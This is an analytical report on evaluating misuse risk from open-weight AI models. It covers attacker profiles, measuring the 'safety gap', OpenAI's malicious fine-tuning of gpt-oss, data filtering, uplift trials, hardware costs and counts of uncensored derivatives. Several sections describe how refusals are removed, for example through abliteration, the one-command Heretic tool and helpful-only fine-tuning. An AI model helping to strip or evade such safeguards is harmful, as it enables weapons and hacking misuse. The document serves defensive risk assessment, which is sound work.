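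RAND also ranks attackers on a single scale, so each tier has all the abilities of the tiers below it. This is convenient for a company deciding how much security to buy, though RAND acknowledges that it is a simplification. Hackers, disgruntled employees and terrorists all fall into the middle tier. A skilled microbiologist with no money doesn't fit anywhere on the scale but is easy to describe using Zhang's six attributes.

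RAND observed that once a state has built its tools and trained its people, it can mount another attack for much less than the first one cost, which also fits Zhang's separation of infrastructure from money. An analyst who compares only budgets will underestimate such an attacker.

### One skilled team can equip everyone else

When a model's weights are open, less skilled attackers can use the work of more skilled ones, which a list of attacker types can obscure. A professional team can remove the model's safeguards and publish the modified version, and ordinary users can then download and run it. Tse and colleagues consider this interaction between types more important than any single type.

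It also qualifies their claim that the risk from the largest open-weight models comes mainly from well-resourced attackers. One team can pay to modify a model for everyone. Each user still needs hardware to run the modified model, or somebody willing to host it, so the claim holds better for running a model than for modifying it.

By the same reasoning, a derivative can improve some of Zhang's attributes but not others. Somebody at S1 gets a model that only a person at S4 could have made. If the team also fine-tuned the model on specialist data, he benefits from that too, and somebody else may have published software that turns the model into an agent. The derivative does not give him a laboratory, accomplices or hands-on experience.

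The adversary OpenAI assumed when testing gpt-oss, with millions of dollars to spend on computing, belongs at S4 and F4. Hardly any of the European terrorist plots in Zhang's data had even a twentieth of that budget. The test can still be relevant to terrorists, because they would not have to pay for the fine-tuning if somebody else did it and published the weights.

Whether anybody would publish a modified model depends partly on their motive. People have published thousands of models with refusals removed, but a state that had spent millions on training a model to design weapons would probably keep it secret. An analyst can therefore reasonably assume that every attacker has a version without refusals, but should assume that poorly funded attackers have an expensively trained weapons model only if the analyst can explain who would train it and why they would share it.

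The evaluator of an open-weight release needs to ask how good a modified version the most skilled likely publisher could produce, and what the least skilled attacker of concern could do with it. Testing novices with the model as released misses the publisher's contribution. If experts both modify the model and carry out the harmful task, the test will overstate what novices can achieve.

### Two profiles and the tests they call for

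Zhang completes two profiles. One is a radicalised researcher with graduate training in microbiology, who works alone over several months with little money and has access to a shared university laboratory. The other is a group of five criminals who want a quick profit. They have moderate funds, rented infrastructure and commercial hacking tools, but know little about their targets. Two tiers do not match his descriptions, so the table shows corrected ones. Its test settings follow his advice on participants and tasks, but the limits on spending, attempts and tools are illustrative additions.

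| | Lone microbiologist | Criminal group |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | S1, P3, C1, I2, F1, T4 | S3, P2, C2, I1, F3, T2 |
| Model | Derivative without refusals | Derivative without refusals |
| Participants | Biologists with a PhD or postdoctoral experience, working alone | Teams of five who are good with AI tools but don't know the target |
| Main task | Planning and solving practical problems | Researching targets and supplying missing know-how |
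| Budget | Under $1,000 in total | $50,000 to $1 million |
| Time | Months, or separate stages of a long project | Up to a week, over several linked sessions |
| Attempts | About five where each needs laboratory work | A hundred or more where software can check the result |
| Tools | Chat window, web search, ordinary laboratory software | Terminal, browser, commercial hacking tools, custom agents |

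A test of the model's factual knowledge would be a poor measure of the risk from the microbiologist, because he already knows most of the facts. Any help he got from the model would be with organising the work and getting past obstacles. Zhang suggests giving the model hints for steps that an attacker could manage alone. Otherwise the model may fail at an early step that the microbiologist would have done himself, and the evaluator won't learn whether it could have helped with a later one. The criminals' main obstacle is missing knowledge, so a test of the model's knowledge of systems like their targets is much more relevant to them.

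The number of attempts can change a result dramatically. Evaluators often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt has probability p of success and the attempts are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 2%, pass@5 is about 10% and pass@100 is about 87%. The same model looks weak by one measure and formidable by the other. (Real attempts are rarely independent. If a model fails because it misunderstands the task, it may fail in the same way a hundred times.)

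Zhang asks which of these figures better reflects an attacker's time and money, but leaves the question open. The answer depends largely on how much time and money the attacker needs to recognise a success. The criminals can run each piece of code against a copy of the target software and keep the one that works, so pass@100 is a fair measure for them. The microbiologist can also generate a hundred answers cheaply, but he can't test a hundred protocols in a shared laboratory in a few months, so he has to use his judgement to choose a few. A test that represents his situation should therefore let the model produce as many answers as he could afford, let the participant select about five, and count only those.

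Spending limits need the same care. Zhang cites work by the UK AI Security Institute in which models succeeded at more cyber tasks when they could generate more text while working, which costs more. If an evaluator stops the criminals' test after $500 of computing and the model has failed, the result is little evidence of what a group with $50,000 could do. The same cap would be generous for the microbiologist, but the evaluator also has to count the free computing he can use through his university, which is part of his infrastructure rather than his budget.

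The criminals' deadline is also a problem because participants who have never seen the test environment spend their first hours learning to use it, whereas a real group would start with tools it knows. Zhang warns that short tests can underestimate attackers for this reason. Letting the teams practise before the week begins would remove most of that underestimate.

A developer that publishes the weights has to consider both profiles and should report the results separately. If the model gives the microbiologist no useful help but lets the criminals break into hospitals, an average of the two scores would misstate the risk from each.

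## Measuring what the model can do without its safeguards

The microbiologist and the criminal group would both start from a derivative of the model that no longer refuses requests, so a developer that wants to know how much its model would help them has to test something similar. Most developers test only the version they are about to publish. Those tests give a lower bound on the capability an attacker could get out of the weights, and the true level can be many times higher.

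### How much refusals can hide

In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, researchers at the nonprofit FAR.AI measured how large the difference can be. They tested five of Meta's Llama 3 models, with 1 billion to 405 billion weights, before and after removing the safeguards. They measured accuracy and willingness to answer separately. Asking dangerous questions and marking the answers against an expert's would have been ideal, but they knew of no benchmark that does this, and publishing one could help attackers.

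For accuracy (A), they used a multiple-choice test whose questions are harmless but call for knowledge related to weapons. They took the option to which the model gave the highest probability, so that a refusal could not count as a wrong answer. For compliance (c), they asked openly dangerous questions and had another AI model judge how often the tested model complied. The product estimates how much dangerous help a user could actually get:

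E = A × c.

The safety gap is E for the stripped model minus E for the released one.

Accuracy on the biology questions rose from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest, and removing the safeguards barely changed it. The released models typically complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests, while those stripped of safeguards complied with up to 95%. By these figures, removing the safeguards would raise the largest model's E from about 0.04 to about 0.81. If the smallest model complied just as readily once stripped, its E would reach only about 0.52.

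E stayed below 0.05 for the released models at almost every size, because the larger models refused more reliably. A tester who looked only at those versions would have seen no increase in danger, even though the models' underlying knowledge grew steadily with size. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models showed the same pattern.

If anything, the product understates the growth. Random guessing on a four-option test scores 25%, so the smallest model's score of 55% corresponds to knowing about 40% of the answers, and the largest model's 85% to knowing about 80%, twice as many. The level of E is less reliable than its direction, because a model that does well on harmless questions may do worse on dangerous ones. FAR.AI acknowledges this limitation and also that two model families are too few to establish a general rule.

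Some refusals are hard to recognise because a scoring program would record them as failures. When Meta tested gpt-oss on hacking challenges for its *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), the model sometimes offered general advice on how to solve a challenge without trying to solve it. Meta calls these responses "soft refusals" and thinks they may help explain why gpt-oss solved none of the hardest challenges.

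Refusals can also weaken or disappear by accident when a company fine-tunes a model on harmless data. If the company then publishes the model, attackers can use it. In a pilot test of derivative models whose safeguards had been deliberately removed, the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point found an "almost complete absence of guardrails".

### Estimating the worst case

To get closer to the worst case, evaluators first make a helpful-only version of the model. An attacker with no skill in AI could download such a version once somebody else had made it. Evaluators may then fine-tune the model on material from a field of concern, such as biology or hacking, as a skilled and well-funded team might. They also give it tools, usually a web browser or a terminal, and software for working through tasks in many steps. Finally, they can allow more attempts or more computing for each answer.

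Removing the safeguards can damage the model, so evaluators have to check for this. FAR.AI asked its stripped models harmless trivia questions and found that fine-tuning typically lowered the quality of their answers by 10 to 30 percentage points, even though their multiple-choice accuracy barely changed. Another removal technique left quality almost unchanged. An evaluator who uses a crude method may therefore test a weaker model than the one a competent attacker would have.

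Reporting a score after each step helps because different attackers can reach different steps. If a model becomes dangerous as soon as it stops refusing, everyone who can run a derivative is a concern. If it becomes dangerous only after millions of dollars of extra training, far fewer people are a concern, unless somebody shares the result.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues published the most detailed example in August 2025. They further trained a near-final copy of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of OpenAI's two open-weight models, with the reinforcement-learning system OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models. The resulting helpful-only version almost never refused unsafe requests and kept its scores on general tests. The researchers then trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity.

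For biology, they taught gpt-oss to search the web while it reasoned and trained it on a mixture of public and internal questions. It trailed human experts most at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so they also had o3 insert mistakes into protocols and trained gpt-oss to find them. They compared the resulting model with a helpful-only o3 and with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

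| Biology test | Task | Human comparison | Fine-tuned gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Write long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | Experts score about 20% | Above the experts, below o3, level with the open-weight models |
| Tacit Knowledge | Answer multiple-choice questions on know-how that is hard to find in writing | Expert consensus scores 80% | One point above o3, about level with Kimi K2 |
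| ProtocolQA | Find errors in laboratory protocols | A strong expert scores 54% | Below the expert and o3, slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| TroubleshootingBench | Work out what went wrong in 52 protocols that are not online | 12 biologists with PhDs set the baseline | Below o3, clearly above the open-weight models |

SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, ran four more tests. On average, fine-tuned gpt-oss performed about as well as o3 on these and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out too late for SecureBio to include them.

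Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser. An attacker with little money can do both by downloading a derivative and connecting it to a search engine, and would probably get much of what the assumed attacker with a seven-figure computing budget got. The expensive training may have added little partly because gpt-oss had already been through extensive reinforcement learning before the test.

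For cybersecurity, the researchers used capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player exploits a flaw to recover hidden text. They trained the model on 264 challenges, most of them at high-school or college level, and kept the professional ones for the final test. They gave it a terminal and a browser, and blocked websites that contained solutions. They also tested it on five simulated computer networks, where it had to carry out several steps of an attack in sequence.

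This training barely improved the model's performance. Its score on the professional challenges rose by less than the margin of error, and every version of gpt-oss scored below o3. On the simulated networks, every model scored zero without hints. Removing refusals could not help because gpt-oss had never refused these tasks. The browser hardly helped either, because the model did not use it 74% of the time and found something useful with it only 4% of the time. Most failures were general ones, in which the model misjudged time limits, used its tools incorrectly or gave up on a promising approach.

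Repeated attempts helped more. OpenAI estimated their value with a version of the pass@k formula that allows for attempts failing in similar ways:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α).

The attempts are independent when α is 1, but when α is 0.5, a hundred attempts are equivalent to only ten independent ones. From the measured scores, OpenAI estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker searching open-source code on his own machine could make that many attempts, but someone trying to break into a live system unnoticed probably could not, since each failure might alert the defenders.

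OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capability available from open-weight models but would not substantially advance it, and that the model's cyber capability was well below the company's High threshold. The evidence supports this for August 2025, with some reservations. The training data was fairly small and contained no previously unknown flaws in real software. The tools were simple, and the team did not restore the biology documents it had filtered out of the original training data. Most of the tests used harmless substitutes for the dangerous tasks, and some margins of error were several points wide.

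The conclusion is also dated. When OpenAI published the study, it was already treating another product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open-weight models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace.

### What a test without fine-tuning can show

Two later assessments used less demanding methods. Thinking Machines, an American AI company, tested its open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small with its own evaluations, then gave four outside organisations early access. FAR.AI looked for dangerous capabilities in cybersecurity and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The other three examined general misuse, harm to vulnerable users, and whether the models might scheme or sabotage their tasks. The company also trained helpful-only versions of both models and ran them on its tests of dangerous knowledge and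 skills.

Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* reports that the helpful-only versions remained comparable to existing open-weight models, so the release was unlikely to add material risk. This test covers an attacker who downloads a copy with the safeguards already removed. It doesn't cover a team that trains the model further in biology or hacking, because the company describes training only for compliance. The company also publishes no scores and doesn't name the models it used for comparison, so outsiders cannot judge how close the results were.

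Meta left fine-tuning out of its assessment of Code World Model, an open-weight coding model with 32 billion parameters. It assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models and so would not fine-tune the model. It compared the released version with Qwen3-Coder, Llama 4 Maverick and gpt-oss-120b.

In the hacking tests, each model had ten attempts at every challenge and 15 minutes per attempt. Code World Model solved 10 of 40 professional capture-the-flag challenges, while the others solved between 7 and 11. None of the four fully broke into any of ten practice machines. Code World Model solved one of Meta's 12 private tasks that required a working exploit, and the others solved one or two. In biology, it performed at or below the level of the other models. Meta rated the risk "moderate" and released the weights.

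Meta is probably right that most malicious users could not retrain a language model. But leaving out fine-tuning also means assuming that no expert will publish a modified version or help a less skilled attacker. That assumption is hard to defend when thousands of derivatives are already available, especially for one scenario in Meta's own risk framework, in which highly skilled people obtain high-impact biological weapons. A group capable of that could presumably find someone to fine-tune a model.

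| | gpt-oss | Inkling | Code World Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versions tested | Released, helpful-only, and trained further in biology or hacking | Released and helpful-only | Released |
| Most capable attacker covered | Skilled team with millions of dollars for computing | Someone with a stripped derivative | Someone who uses the model as published |
| What the results support | An estimate of worst-case capability, limited by the training and tools | An estimate of what removing refusals adds, with no published scores | A comparison between unmodified models |

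Removing refusals seems unlikely to raise every model's score by the same amount, since refusals affect some models more than others. Comparing unmodified models could therefore give a misleading picture of their relative capabilities. If gpt-oss refused some of the hardest challenges and Code World Model did not, Meta's results make Code World Model look relatively stronger than it is. The results would understate Code World Model's relative strength if it refused more than gpt-oss did.

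OpenAI's results suggest how much Meta may have missed by leaving out malicious fine-tuning. In cybersecurity, it may have missed little, because fine-tuning hardly changed gpt-oss's scores. In biology, removing refusals raised gpt-oss's score on one test from zero to above the expert baseline, but that test's questions were openly dangerous. Refusals were low overall on Meta's biology tests, and gpt-oss refused 3–4% of the time on two of them. Meta's limited tools may have mattered more. Its hacking agents had only two basic programming tools, and Meta says better ones might reveal more capability. It also accepts that a fuller evaluation would include malicious fine-tuning and says it plans to explore this.

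*Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviews 37 model families released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. It proposes four evaluation standards, together called proportional evaluation, to account for risks that tests designed for closed models miss. Only one family met all four standards, and most met none. These results don't measure how dangerous the other 36 families are, but if one of them has a reassuring safety report, it is worth checking carefully which version the developer tested.

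### Safeguards that stay in the weights

Some safeguards should still work in a downloaded copy, and evaluators can test whether they do. The most promising is removing hazardous material from the training data.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) studied filtering dangerous biology out of a model's training data. Casper, who worked on that study, and his colleagues cite it as part of the evidence that filtering can greatly reduce a model's knowledge of the subject. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, though it also removed many harmless documents. Thinking Machines cites the study as early evidence that developers can filter data this way without harming unrelated abilities.

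The results for gpt-oss were weaker. OpenAI filtered its training data for hazardous material and roughly halved the amount taken from several biology datasets. To test the effect of the halving, Wallace and colleagues trained both gpt-oss and o4-mini to stop refusing, then compared them. o4-mini is a hosted model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been reduced in this way. If the reduction had worked, gpt-oss should have done worse in biology, but the two models performed about equally.

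This is much stronger evidence against halving the data than against thorough filtering, because a model can learn a fact from half as many documents if enough of them contain it. In the research that Casper and colleagues review, removing data on an entire scientific field works better than removing data on a narrow topic or filtering out a general tendency such as toxicity. They leave open whether filtering can work for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

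Even after thorough filtering, an attacker can paste a scientific paper into the prompt or connect the model to a search engine. Thinking Machines adds that a model with strong general reasoning might work out some of what its developer removed. Evaluators should therefore test filtered models with a browser and relevant documents. The browser accounted for much of gpt-oss's improvement in biology, so testing without one could make filtering look far more effective than it would be against a real attacker.

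Developers can also try to make a model resist harmful fine-tuning, an approach called tamper resistance, but the results so far are poor. A technical update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) reports that researchers have reversed these protections by fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples. Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so the realistic aim is to make undoing it difficult and expensive.

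A claim that a model "resists tampering" means little without details of the attack it resisted. A developer could instead report how much data, computing power and skill its testers needed to break the protection using several methods of attack. For example, a protection that costs $100,000 to break would stop the lone microbiologist, unless somebody else had already paid to break it and published the unprotected model.

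### What trials with people add

A model meets OpenAI's threshold for High capability in biology if it gives novices meaningful help beyond what they could manage without it. None of the gpt-oss tests involved a novice. The model answered questions by itself, and the researchers inferred from its scores how useful it might be to a person.

That inference can be wrong in either direction. A novice may not know what to ask, may fail to notice a bad answer, or may be unable to carry out a good one. But he can also see things that a text-only test leaves out. If an experiment fails, he can describe the result to the model, ask for an explanation and try again.

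An uplift trial measures the person's performance directly. Researchers randomly assign some participants to use a model and others to work without it, usually with ordinary internet search, and give both groups the same task. The uplift is the difference between the groups' success rates, or their ratio. Readers need both figures because an increase from 2% to 8% and an increase from 20% to 80% are both fourfold, but the second would make far more people capable of an attack.

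The trial by Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities found a fourfold gain in accuracy, which is much better evidence of what people can do with a model than a benchmark score is. But answering a question about a laboratory procedure correctly is easier than carrying out a successful experiment.

The result of any such trial also depends on whether the model refused participants' requests. Suppose, hypothetically, that 10% of novices succeed with internet search and 30% succeed with a helpful-only model. If the trial instead uses a model whose refusals leave half of the participants with only internet search, about 20% of them will succeed. The trial would measure an uplift of 10 percentage points, although an attacker using an open-weight derivative without refusals could expect 20.

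The smaller figure might be right for a hosted model, but only if real attackers gave up as easily as the volunteers. Someone who wants to cause harm may spend weeks looking for a way around a refusal that a volunteer might skip. Participants with access to several models can also switch to whichever one refuses least. A trial report should therefore state which versions people used, how often those versions refused, and whether participants could try jailbreaks or change models. Otherwise, readers cannot tell whether the trial assumed restricted or unrestricted access.

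Laboratory trials are also slow and expensive, so they tend to be small. Suppose 75 novices attempt a task without AI and another 75 attempt it with the model. If about 5% of novices can complete the task without AI, about four people in the first group would succeed. If the model doubled the success rate, about eight in the second group would succeed, but a difference of four people could easily be due to chance. A trial of this size that found no significant effect would therefore not rule out a doubling. Researchers can get more information from the same participants by measuring how far each one progressed, provided the intermediate steps matter to the attack.

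Developers may release better models before a trial ends, so benchmarks are useful for checking each new model quickly. Occasional trials show how well benchmark scores predict what people can do with a model.

### Independent tests of newer models

Governments and outside companies have tested several of the leading Chinese open-weight models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, so any filters around Z.ai's hosted service did not affect the results. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) concludes that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released in June 2026, but its hacking scores were well below those of the strongest closed models.

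| Model | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | 21.4% | 39.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (open-weight) | Not tested | About 32%, estimated from a subset |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2% | 65.6% |

ExploitBench gives the model a known flaw in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome and measures how powerful an exploit it can build. CTF-Archive contains 285 difficult capture-the-flag challenges. For these tests, CAISI switched off the filters around the closed models, but it tested every model with its trained refusals intact.

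A helpful-only version of GLM-5.2 would probably score about the same on exploit writing. Although the model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, it never refused in a separate check on ten ExploitBench tasks. Further training in exploit writing could raise the score, but CAISI did not try that.

CAISI's biology results support a weaker conclusion. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions more often and in more detail than the American models, but CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct. In FAR.AI's terms, CAISI measured c without A, so the test shows how willing the model is to help but not how useful its help would be.

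According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking and dual-use biology tasks set by SaferAI, a safety nonprofit. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark. These results may differ from CAISI's because CAISI's 30 requests stated a malicious purpose, whereas a dual-use task can look like ordinary research. Claude's safeguards also kept SaferAI from measuring its hacking ability, so the missing score is not evidence that Claude was bad at hacking.

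Other testers broadly agree with CAISI about how capable GLM-5.2 is. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* rates it about equal to Claude Opus 4.6 on narrow hacking tasks. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* places it in a similar range, but found that it solved nothing in two sets of longer, harder tasks. In one set, it often completed the reconnaissance or an early stage of the attack but failed to finish the attack.

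An attacker who can do the later stages himself might still benefit from that partial progress. An evaluator could test this by completing the failed step for the model and letting it continue, as Meta did with its practice machines. Fine-tuning on hacking might also help, although it did little for gpt-oss, which failed in similar ways.

Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model, did worse than the best closed models at writing exploits. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that American and British government testers gave it the 41 ExploitBench tasks in July 2026. Kimi K3 never ran code of its own choosing on the target, the most serious outcome in the test, while the most capable closed models, with their safeguards off, did so on an average of 20 tasks. Refusals alone seem unlikely to explain such a large difference. The result is weaker evidence about what a skilled team could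 achieve after training Kimi K3 to write exploits.

In August, Z.ai said it would delay publishing the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) says the company planned to use the delay to test and strengthen its safety and security controls. Two weeks is probably enough to make a helpful-only version and run the standard hacking benchmarks on it, but it leaves little time for extensive fine-tuning and almost none for a trial with human participants.

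## Finding out who can obtain, run and modify the weights

A capability test shows what a model could do for someone who already has it running, which gives an upper bound on the risk. Anyone with enough disk space can download Kimi K3, but running it at a useful speed takes processors worth several hundred thousand dollars, or an account with a company that owns them. To estimate the actual risk, an analyst has to work out which attackers can run the model, which can modify it, and who could notice or stop them.

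### Three kinds of access

*Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes release from access. A developer releases a model by making it available, but people have access only if they can use it. The paper describes access along three axes. Resourcing is the hardware, electricity and money needed to store, run and adapt the model. Technical usability covers the user's skill, tools that make up for a lack of it, such as a chat window or ready-made software, and rules on who is eligible. Utility is whether the model suits the user's purpose, including whether it works in the user's language, processes images, accepts long documents and has information about recent events.

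Solaiman and colleagues applied these axes to four of the strongest language models of early 2025.

| | Llama 3.1 405B (open) | DeepSeek v3 (open) | GPT-4 (closed) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processors to run it oneself | 12 H100s | 8 H200s | Not possible | Not possible |
| API price per million tokens, input / output | $5 / $16 | $0.27 / $1.10 | $10 / $30 | $3 / $15 |
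| Who offers an API | Other companies | Developer and others | Developer and others | Developer and others |
| Fine-tuning | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Longest input, in tokens | 128,000 | 128,000 | 128,000 | 200,000 |

The models and prices are long out of date, but the pattern is still useful. All four models had a chat interface, an API and some way to fine-tune them, so someone who rented one would have noticed little difference between open and closed models. Llama's output cost slightly more than Claude's, so openness didn't guarantee a low price. The main difference is in hardware, which matters only to people who run the model themselves.

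### From parameters to processors

The weights have to fit in the memory of the processors that run them. Their size follows from the number of parameters and the number of bits that store each one:

memory in GB = parameters in billions × bits per parameter ÷ 8.

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *China* (2026), a briefing from the risk consultancy AKE Group. Compressed to 4 bits each, which is heavy but common, the parameters take up 1,400 GB. An Nvidia H200, a data-centre AI processor, has 141 GB of memory. Ten H200s would hold the weights with 10 GB to spare, but running the model also takes memory for the conversation it is processing. Solaiman and colleagues put this overhead at around 20%. The table includes this overhead for Kimi K3 and Thinking Machines' two models, and uses the early-2025 price of about $32,000 per H200.

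| Model | Parameters | Weights at 4 bits | H200s for the weights alone | H200s with 20% overhead | Cost of the processors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | 10 | 12 | $384,000 |
| Inkling | 975 billion | 488 GB | 4 | 5 | $160,000 |
| Inkling-Small | 276 billion | 138 GB | 1 | 2 | $64,000 |

Servers, cooling and electricity cost extra. Long inputs also need more than 20%: a full-length conversation with Llama 3.1 405B takes up 123 GB by itself. If a developer publishes its weights at 8 or 16 bits per parameter, the memory figures double or quadruple until somebody makes a compressed copy. (The formula also exposes a slip in *Beyond Release*, which gives DeepSeek v3's 8-bit size as about 1.3 TB. The model has 671 billion parameters, so the 8-bit weights take up about 671 GB, and 1.3 TB is their 16-bit size.)

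Few attackers would need to buy this hardware, because they could rent it. Suppose a cloud company rents out H200s for $3 an hour each, a price invented for illustration. The twelve needed to run Kimi K3 would cost $36 an hour, or about $6,000 a week. The criminal group in Zhang's profiles has a week and at least $50,000, enough to pay for that week eight times over. The lone microbiologist has less than $1,000, which would pay for at most about 27 hours. If he switched the machines off between sessions, he could use them for roughly an hour a week for six months, long enough to ask a great many questions. He could run Inkling-Small for six times as long with the same money.

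At anything like that price, money wouldn't stop either of them. Lack of skill might stop the microbiologist, who has only used AI through existing apps and would have to set up a model across a dozen processors. Tse and colleagues claim that misuse of the largest models will come mainly from well-resourced attackers. That claim therefore depends more on expertise than on hardware, except where attackers don't want a cloud account in their name and would have to buy the machines.

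A user can also run a large model slowly by keeping most of the weights in ordinary computer memory, which is much cheaper than GPU memory, and waiting far longer for each answer. That might suit the microbiologist, but it would be far too slow for criminals who want to make a hundred attempts at an exploit within a few days.

### What it takes to change a model

Full fine-tuning needs much more memory than running a model, because the computer also has to store a correction for every weight and usually a record of earlier corrections. Solaiman and colleagues give a figure of 3.25 TB for Llama 3.1 405B, eight times the model's size at 8 bits. That would fill 41 H100s, which would cost just over $1 million. If Kimi K3 needed the same amount per parameter, its full fine-tuning would take about 160 H200s. Renting them for a week at $3 an hour each would cost about $80,000, excluding the cost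 of collecting data and repeating failed runs.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) needs less hardware than full fine-tuning because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. A variant called QLoRA does this with a compressed model. Both methods bring the hardware needed for a modest change much closer to what is needed to run the model, but they can give worse results than full fine-tuning. Anyone using them still needs specialist data and the judgement to tell whether the change worked.

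Removing a model's refusals is even easier. One method, abliteration, finds the pattern of internal activity that goes with refusing and suppresses it. This took a working knowledge of how language models are built until late 2025, when a programmer published Heretic, a free tool that does it with one typed command. Garcia, May and colleagues (2026), in *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, found that producers published about 89 new models without refusals a month on Hugging Face before Heretic and about 338 afterwards. Within its first month, Heretic was used to make more than half of new such models.

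Who can modify the model depends on the change they want to make. Anybody who can load it into memory can probably remove its refusals, but teaching it new biology takes a team.

### Smaller models and later years

A model needs less powerful hardware as people quantise or prune it. They can also distil it, which means training a smaller model to imitate it. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 needs a rack of processors, but a distilled version with 8 billion parameters runs on a personal computer. At 4 bits per parameter, its weights take up 4 GB.

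Compression usually reduces a model's abilities, so the small version of a dangerous model may not be dangerous. A risk report that takes its capability score from the full model and its hardware estimate from the compressed one can therefore overstate what an attacker with limited hardware could do. Evaluators can avoid this by repeating the most important tests on the versions that poorer attackers could use.

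An attacker can also become more capable just by waiting, because processors get cheaper and newer small models match older large ones. Kimi K3's compressed weights, at 1.4 TB, would fit on an ordinary external drive, so someone who can't run the model this year can keep the file until he can. By then defenders may have better tools too, and the model's knowledge of software will be older, but the number of people who can run it will probably still grow.

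### Counting the models without refusals

Most attackers won't have to modify a model themselves, because others have already published versions without safeguards. Garcia and colleagues, of the AI security company 10a Labs, searched Hugging Face for words in English, Chinese and Japanese that suggest a model's safeguards have been removed, and went through everything that 15 prolific producers had published. They used GPT-5 to classify the 17,727 repositories they found. This identified 3,471 original models whose makers had deliberately removed the safeguards between January 2024 and early March 2026, along with 8,164 compressed copies of such models, 547 merges and 178 datasets for making more.

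Nobody checked the classifier's decisions by hand, so some of those models may not belong in the count. Others are missing, because the search covered only one website and depended on makers advertising what they had done. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reported a higher count of 11,598 uncensored models among more than 700,000 on Hugging Face. It used a different method and covered an earlier period, so the two figures do not show that the number has fallen.

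These totals give a poor idea of who has a dangerous model. About 41% of the entries in Garcia and colleagues' data have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, a size that suits laptops and home graphics cards. Thousands of small uncensored models are not as dangerous as one uncensored Kimi K3. The "uncensored" label is also unreliable. Garcia and colleagues cite work by Sokhansanj in which uncensored models complied with only 74.1% of unsafe requests. For a particular release, the analyst should look for uncensored versions of the developer's previous model, at similar size, and see how soon they appeared and how well they worked.

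Download figures need similar care. Lin and colleagues report an average of 15,461 downloads per uncensored model, but the tenth most popular had over 2.5 million, so the top ten account for at least a seventh of the total and a typical model has far fewer downloads than the average. Download counts also don't show how many people use a model. *The ATOM Report* (2026), a study of how people use open language models, points out that automated systems download the same files repeatedly, while a company may download a model once and serve it to thousands of customers. A criminal who downloaded a model once and shared it with others would also add only one download to the count.

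### What hosts and repositories can control

People without the hardware or skill to run a model can rent access from a company that runs it for them, which is the cheapest way to use one. At DeepSeek v3's price in early 2025, the microbiologist's $1,000 would have bought around 900 million tokens of output, far more than he could read. But the company could watch him, limit his requests or block him, which nobody could do if he ran the model himself.

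| How the attacker uses the model | What he needs | Who could notice or stop him |
|---|---|---|
| Closed model from its developer | An account and a small fee | The developer |
| Open-weight model from a third-party host | An account and a small fee | The host |
| Open-weight model on rented processors | Hourly rent and some engineering skill | The cloud company, which sees the account and the bill but usually not the prompts |
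| Large model on his own processors | A large sum up front and the same skill | Nobody, once he has the file |
| Small derivative on a laptop | A free program | Nobody, once he has the file |

Each host decides whether to use these powers. Venice.ai sells access to 144 models and advertises several of them as uncensored. It paid the creator of Dolphin, a popular family of uncensored models, to make one specially, and reports that the result refuses only 2.2% of the time. Its Venice Uncensored 1.1 costs $0.20 per million input tokens. Garcia and colleagues also found 110 applications that let people use uncensored models by sending messages on Telegram. So the microbiologist doesn't need to learn how to set up a model if he is willing to trust a stranger with his questions.

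Repositories, the websites that store the files, have less information because they see only the download. Some set a condition for downloading. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) explains that the developers of the Swiss model family Apertus put a gate on their Hugging Face page that records the user's agreement to an acceptable-use policy. The record of who agreed may deter a few people, but agreeing to a policy does not show what someone intends to do with the model.

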